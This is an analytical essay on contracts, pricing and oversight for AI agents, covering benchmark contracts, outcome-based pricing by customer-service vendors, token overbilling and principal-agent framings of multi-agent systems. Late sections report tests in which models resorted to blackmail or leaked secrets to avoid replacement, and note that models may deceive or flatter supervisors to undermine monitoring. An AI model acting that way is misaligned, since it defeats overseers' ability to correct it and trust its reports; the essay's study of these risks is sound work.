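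In a conversation benchmark, GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Under the contract with the lowest average payment, the principal paid only for the top grade. When the principal didn't know the operator's costs, this contract paid an average of $4.82 per million tokens and $12.20 for a top grade. Another contract had a maximum payment of $6.63 but a higher average of $5.48. An operator that dislikes risk might prefer the second contract, which also pays something for average work. The dollar amounts are rough estimates based on electricity prices, so they are less reliable than the comparison between contracts.

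In their later paper, Saig and colleagues study when the principal should pay for a closer look at the work. In their first example, the operator chooses among GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o to answer 805 questions. The principal can see for free whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, and can pay people to judge whether it is better than GPT-4 Turbo's answer. An answer that is better is worth $2.

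Under the best contract, the principal pays 3 cents for each long answer without checking it, has people judge every short answer, and pays 47 cents for each short answer that wins. A profit-maximising operator would then use GPT-4o, and the principal would keep $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than with the best contract that doesn't vary its checks.

That figure depends on the operator having only three options, but an operator can also tell any of the models to write shorter or longer answers. If short answers often win, the operator could earn more by making every answer short, and the principal would have to pay for many more comparisons. If short answers rarely win, the operator could ask for long ones and collect 3 cents each time without any check. The contract uses length as evidence of which model the operator used, but length may no longer be good evidence once payment depends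 on it.

Saig and colleagues' second example uses the success rates of six OpenAI models on 500 software issues. The principal starts with two tests and can then pay for a larger set of eight. When tests are cheap, the principal runs the larger set under the best contract if both of the first tests pass. If tests cost more, the principal runs it only if both fail, presumably because the best model seldom fails both. If they cost more still, the principal never runs it. The calculation treats test results as independent, though two tests of the same patch often fail for the same reason. Simple rules of this kind remained optimal in additional experiments that allowed for some correlation.

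### Recruiting agents that learn from rewards

*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts on agents that learn by repeatedly playing a game, rather than on language models. The payment is part of the reward these agents learn from, so the contract can directly affect their behaviour, which is harder to do with a sentence in a prompt.

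In the game, five harvesters collect apples, which grow only if someone keeps a river clean. The principal can recruit up to five cleaners and pay them through a tax on the harvesters' rewards. The best contract in the experiment recruited all five and set the tax at 4%. The harvesters' return was 49.96, compared with 30.27 when the principal recruited nobody. The cleaners earned 0.28, just above the minimum of zero the principal had to guarantee them. This agrees with the theory, in which a principal pays no more than it needs to.

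But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the payment, because the principal also had five more agents. A test with five cleaners and no tax would have separated the two effects.

Finding this contract was also slow. Every new combination of team size and tax rate required training the agents again, so Molina Concha and colleagues tried only 20 combinations in each search. They picked the first ten to explore the range, then used a statistical model of the results so far to pick the rest. A principal with dozens of different agents to choose from could test only a tiny fraction of the possible teams this way.

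### Too few options to test the hardness theorems

No agent in these six studies has a large number of optional steps to combine. Malenfant's models choose between two actions, and Sreenivas and Larson's algorithm chooses among 42 options. The contracts calculated from benchmark scores are for an operator with three or six models. In Su's experiment with real models, the experimenter chose the resources. The learning agents in the river game can move in a huge number of ways, but the principal sets only a team size and a tax rate. Nobody knows the best contract for that game, so the result can't be compared with it.

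A computer can compare all the options when there are only a few dozen. Saig and colleagues prove that when the principal can pay for closer checks, it can be NP-hard to find a contract that earns even a fixed fraction of the optimum. But they prove that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of models is fixed, and their examples have too few models for this difficulty to arise.

A real test would need an agent that can combine many overlapping steps, but it could still be fairly small. Suppose an operator can run any of eight automatic checks on a patch, and some of them catch the same flaws. There are 255 non-empty sets of checks, and possibly as many critical values. Running each check once on the same 500 patches takes 4,000 runs and is enough to estimate every set's success probability. An experimenter could then calculate the most profitable set at any share and measure how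 often a language model chooses it. No experiment of a fixed size can confirm or refute an NP-hardness theorem, but if models often missed the most profitable set, the principal would have to design its contract around the choices they actually make.

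## Deployed AI agents: how they are paid and directed

Buyers of AI work mostly choose from a seller's price list. Sellers charge by the token, by subscription, per task attempted, or per task that succeeds. These pricing schemes give the operator very different incentives.

Suppose an operator can add a review to a coding job. The review uses 300,000 tokens, which cost the operator $1.80, and raises the probability of a working patch from 0.7 to 0.9. The operator could also spend the same number of tokens on a step that achieves nothing.

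| How the client pays | Operator's gain from the review | Operator's gain from the useless step |
|---|---|---|
| $10 per million tokens | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Subscription | −$1.80 | −$1.80 |
| Fixed price per task | −$1.80 | −$1.80 |
| $12 per working patch | $0.60 | −$1.80 |

Only the last scheme makes the operator do the review and skip the useless step. The table covers a single job. An operator that wants the client to come back has another reason to do good work under any of the four schemes.

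Yuheng Bu and Yueyuan Ma argued in a 2026 position paper that prices for AI agents should depend more on outcomes. According to Sreenivas and Larson, Bu and Ma object that token prices give operators too little reason to make an effort the client can't see. A token price rewards only effort that uses more tokens, which is why the operator in the table does the review when the client pays by the token. An operator gains nothing by finding a shorter route to the answer, and if it charges for a strong model while secretly running a cheap one, it keeps the difference.

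### Token bills that the buyer can't check

Clients who pay by the token also rely on the provider's count. A model can produce the same text from different sequences of tokens, for example "contract" as one token or as "con" and "tract". The client sees the text, and the provider reports how many tokens it took. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives the provider a financial reason to report a longer sequence than the model produced.

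A provider could reassure clients by disclosing how likely its model is to choose each next token, so that an implausible sequence would stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that a provider who does this can't expect to find the longest plausible sequence in polynomial time. But their heuristic algorithm often found sequences long enough to bring a dishonest provider a significant gain. Computational hardness therefore gives the buyer little protection here, because a provider can profit from overcharging without finding the longest sequence.

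They also prove that a pricing scheme removes the reason to misreport only if each token's price is proportional to its number of characters. If every character has the same price, the only such scheme is pay-per-character. The provider's profit margin then varies from token to token, but the researchers give a rule for switching that keeps the average margin unchanged. Clients can count the characters in an answer themselves, but not those in reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. Longer answers would also still cost more, so the provider would still have a reason to pad them.

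Another remedy is to audit the bills. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez studied this in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), and *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) looks for inflated token counts without access to the provider's systems.

### What counts as a success

Customer service is the main market in which sellers charge by outcome. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out what Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges for its AI agent, Fin. A client pays 99 cents for a resolved conversation, or for a handoff to a person if the client has set Fin up to make it. In sales, Fin checks prospects against the client's criteria, and the client pays $9.99 for each one that passes and 99 cents for each one that fails. Intercom charges at most once per conversation.

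A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, even in frustration. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. Intercom does charge when a customer asks for a person but stops replying after Fin requests more details, if the client has switched on the setting that collects those details.

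Silence is a cheap test of success, but it weakens the incentive. Let f be the probability that Fin really solves the problem, and suppose a fraction φ of its failures pass as successes. Intercom then receives its fee with probability

f + φ(1 − f).

If better work raises f by 0.1, the probability of payment rises by only 0.1(1 − φ). With φ = 0.3, a price of 99 cents gives Intercom no more incentive to improve than 69 cents would with a perfect test of success. The terms don't include a figure for φ. Clients can look up every conversation they paid for, so they could reread a couple of hundred and count the failures.

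The sales prices give Intercom a different incentive. Although the client writes the criteria, Fin decides whether a prospect meets them, and Intercom earns $9 more when Fin accepts a doubtful prospect than when it rejects one. The client's sales team may waste time on a doubtful prospect that Fin accepts.

Zendesk, a competitor, counts a resolution if the AI agent solves the customer's problem without help from a person and a language model confirms it, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. When the company announced new terms in May 2026, TechRadar reported that a dedicated Zendesk evaluation model would now verify every resolution. Having a model read the conversation should be more reliable than inferring success from the customer's silence. But Zendesk owns the model and earns more when it confirms a resolution, whereas contract theory assumes that both sides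 can see whether the job succeeded.

The available price comes from a press report, TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*, which puts it at roughly $1.20 to $1.50 per resolution for clients who commit to a volume and says the check is made within 72 hours. A separate Zendesk notice describes annual allowances for clients on certain subscriptions. Since January 2026, these clients can pause the service when the allowance runs out or pay for the excess. If a client is unlikely to reach its limit, an extra resolution brings Zendesk no extra money, so its incentive is closer to that of a subscription.

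Other sellers charge for activity. Salesforce launched its Agentforce service at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent resolved the issue, and later began charging about 10 cents for each action the agent takes. TNW points out that clients also pay for actions that fail.

The news site The Information reported that OpenAI now lets some of its largest customers pay only for completed work. OpenAI has not announced this, and TNW could not verify it. The prices and terms are unknown.

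For jobs less clear-cut than a support conversation, the two sides may also disagree about what caused the result. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* quotes the payments company Stripe warning that a sale might come from a marketing campaign or the time of year rather than the software. Luck can also hurt the operator, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that the payment should make up for the risk that good work fails for outside reasons, such as a recession during an advertising campaign. Contract theory handles both kinds of luck by averaging over many jobs, but the client still needs to know how often it would have succeeded without the operator. If it would have succeeded half the time, half the fees it pays to an operator that always succeeds are for sales it would have made anyway.

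### Posted prices and optimal contracts

None of these sources describes a buyer who computes an optimal contract or tries to. The evidence is limited, because large customers negotiate their terms privately. But buyers who pay public prices have little to compute, because the seller posts one price for many clients and each client decides whether to buy. In the theory, the principal chooses the share and the agent accepts or rejects it.

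A posted price is a different share of the value for each client. If a resolved conversation saves one client $5 and another $20, then 99 cents is a share of about 0.2 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Suppose an extra check would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points. Intercom would earn another 9.9 cents per conversation, so it has no immediate reason to run the check if the check costs 15 cents. The check would save the second client $2 per conversation, but that client can't offer to pay more under the posted price.

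A seller that spends 30 cents on each conversation and resolves half of them has to charge at least 60 cents per resolution to break even. TNW suggests that such prices cluster around a dollar because the seller has to recover the cost of failures from the successes. Not all buyers want the seller to take on that risk. In a survey by the research firm Futurum Group, 43% preferred to pay for what they use and 27% for outcomes.

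Academic proposals for pricing AI work are also far simpler than the contracts in the hardness proofs. In *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing*, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026) use principal-agent theory to help consulting firms choose among five kinds of fee, including hourly, subscription and outcome-based fees. They expect AI to make consultants' work harder for clients to observe at first, but to make results easier to measure later, as the systems become part of clients' operations.

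In *A Commodity Indexed Pricing Framework for Autonomous AI Agents*, Dalmia borrows a formula from liquefied natural gas contracts, in which the price is the sum of an infrastructure charge, a fixed multiple of the value delivered, and a constant. Dalmia avoids paying purely by outcome because a provider could face catastrophic computing costs on a job that goes wrong. If the infrastructure charge follows market prices for computation, the operator can't raise it by using more tokens, and only the value term rewards good work. But if the charge follows the operator's own bill, the client is again paying by the token.

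### When one firm runs every agent

Many multi-agent systems involve no payment between agents. One firm runs both the orchestrator, a model that splits up the job, and the sub-agents that do the parts. The firm pays for all the tokens and keeps all the value of the work.

Cost figures for such systems are scarce. TNW mentions a developer who ran a hundred agents in parallel and used $1.3 million worth of OpenAI tokens in thirty days. That is about $433 per agent per day, or $18 an hour around the clock. TNW calls this an extreme case and doesn't report what the agents achieved. ChatDev, a much smaller system of the same kind, is better documented. Its agents used most of their tokens on code review. Neither system paid its sub-agents.

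The firm also directs its sub-agents by writing their prompts, capping their token budgets and deciding which tools they may use. It can read their logs and have them redo work. Su observes that personal agents such as Meta's Muse are subject to many of the same controls, but that the user sets the permissions once and buys a subscription tier, so the agent never earns or loses resources through its results.

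These controls can be worth a lot. In the three-step job, hidden action costs the principal $150 if a success is worth $1,000. A firm with the same costs and success rates as an outside specialist therefore does better to run the agents itself if supervision costs less than $150. The specialist might, however, be better at the work.

A firm that does the work in-house has no conflict over pay and no contract to design. It only has to find the set of steps S with the highest value after costs, f(S) − c(S). This is easy when f is additive or supermodular, even though the best team contract is hard to find in both cases. When steps overlap, the firm's problem can still be NP-hard, because it is the same one an outside operator would face if it received the whole reward.

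A firm with a reliable test can use reruns in place of both planning and pay. Suppose each attempt at a patch costs $2 and passes with probability 0.6. Running the agent until it passes takes 1.67 attempts and costs $3.33 on average. This assumes that failures are independent, but an agent that misunderstands a bug once may well misunderstand it again. Without a reliable test, as with an open-ended research report, the firm can't tell when to stop.

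Most firms that run their own sub-agents buy the model from another company. Even if they read all their own logs, they may not know whether the provider has switched to a cheaper model or overreported token use, so the hidden-action problem is between the firm and its model provider.

### Whether sub-agents have something to gain

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economic theory applies even when the principal and the agent are both language models in the same system, because sub-agents have information the orchestrator lacks and may have goals of their own.

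The first part is convincing up to a point. Each sub-agent sees material that it doesn't automatically pass on, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Reading the full record can take a person longer than doing the job, and the combined records may not fit into the text an orchestrating model can process at once. If a hundred sub-agents each produce a record of 200,000 tokens, a model that can process a million tokens could read only a twentieth of the total at a time.

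Rauba and colleagues go further and overstate the case by saying that there would be little reason to delegate if monitoring were free. A firm may use sub-agents simply to do many tasks at once, and running tests on a patch usually takes much less work than writing it.

Rauba and colleagues draw their evidence for separate goals mainly from tests in simulated settings. They quote Anthropic research in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They describe two forms of such scheming in economic terms. If a model secretly works against its principal now, that is moral hazard. If it behaves well until people trust it and then pursues its own aims, that is adverse selection, in which the agent hides what kind of agent it is.

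These labels are reasonable, but they don't show that payment would help. In the paper's worked example, an employer hires a gold miner and can't see how hard he works. The employer earns an average of $1,000 with a fixed wage and about $1,433 with a $100 bonus for a rich find. The bonus works because the miner bears the effort and keeps the money. The models in the simulated tests acted to keep running or to complete a goal, and a share of the reward would not have helped them do either. Malenfant's experiments showed that some language models respond to payoffs stated in a prompt, but others ignored them.

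Rauba and colleagues admit that the notion of a contract is ill-defined for language models. They defend assuming that these models maximise a payoff on the grounds that developers train them to optimise objectives. But the training objective may differ from the payoff that a principal later names.

Mechanism design, a broader framework than the contract model, fits current practice better. Economists describe a mechanism as a rule about which outcomes are possible plus a rule about who gets paid. A firm that limits its sub-agents' budgets and permissions uses only the first rule.

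Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, are more doubtful about treating language models as agents. An agency relationship requires both sides to agree to it, and they argue that a language model can't truly agree. A principal who wants to change the model's incentives would first have to know what motivates it, or assume that it responds as a person would. Monitoring doesn't require knowing what motivates the model, but the model can undermine monitoring by flattering or deceiving its supervisor.

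Random checks also work differently on sub-agents than on human workers. A worker who knows that the boss inspects one job in twenty may do all twenty properly to avoid a penalty, but a sub-agent that loses nothing when it fails a check doesn't have that incentive. The firm can still use the checks to learn how often the sub-agent skips steps, and then change the prompt or the model.

### Monitoring, trust and responsibility

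*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives payment a minor role in its account of delegation. It defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions that assign tasks and transfer authority and responsibility, with clear roles and ways to establish trust. How closely the principal should supervise depends on the task. If a proof checker can verify the result, the principal doesn't need to trust the agent. Open-ended research requires a trusted agent or expensive human oversight, and irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, call for tighter limits on what the agent may do.

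The hardness theorems leave out most of this because they take the set of possible steps as given and assume that the worst outcome is a job worth nothing.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe risks that no single agent's pay would address. Current models usually carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. If a slightly misunderstood request passes from one agent to a second and then to a third, each may follow its instructions correctly while the result drifts from what the client wanted. The researchers suggest that agents should sometimes stop and question an ambiguous request. An operator paid per success might build agents that do this, but only if the client's test of success detects the misunderstanding.

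Legal responsibility gives principals another reason to supervise. Gabison and Xian explain that under US law, a principal who fails to take reasonable care in choosing or supervising an agent can be liable for the harm it causes. A principal with enough control over an agent can also be liable for the agent's own wrongdoing, but not for an independent contractor's. If courts applied these rules to AI, a firm that ran its own sub-agents would gain control over the work and take on more of the risk. Gabison and Xian want AI providers and users to divide that risk by contract. A provider that agreed to pay for damage would accept the kind of penalty that the theorems rule out.

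Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious than Rauba and colleagues about whether agents have goals of their own. They think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they acknowledge that models have behaved deceptively in controlled tests. They expect this to change when agents act for different people and companies and hire one another. They cite Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) among works on the infrastructure for such markets. In such markets, an orchestrator might choose between doing a task itself, using a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, and hiring an outside agent it may never have worked with. Contract theory fits the outside agent best, because that agent's owner pays for the computation and may not let the orchestrator read the logs.
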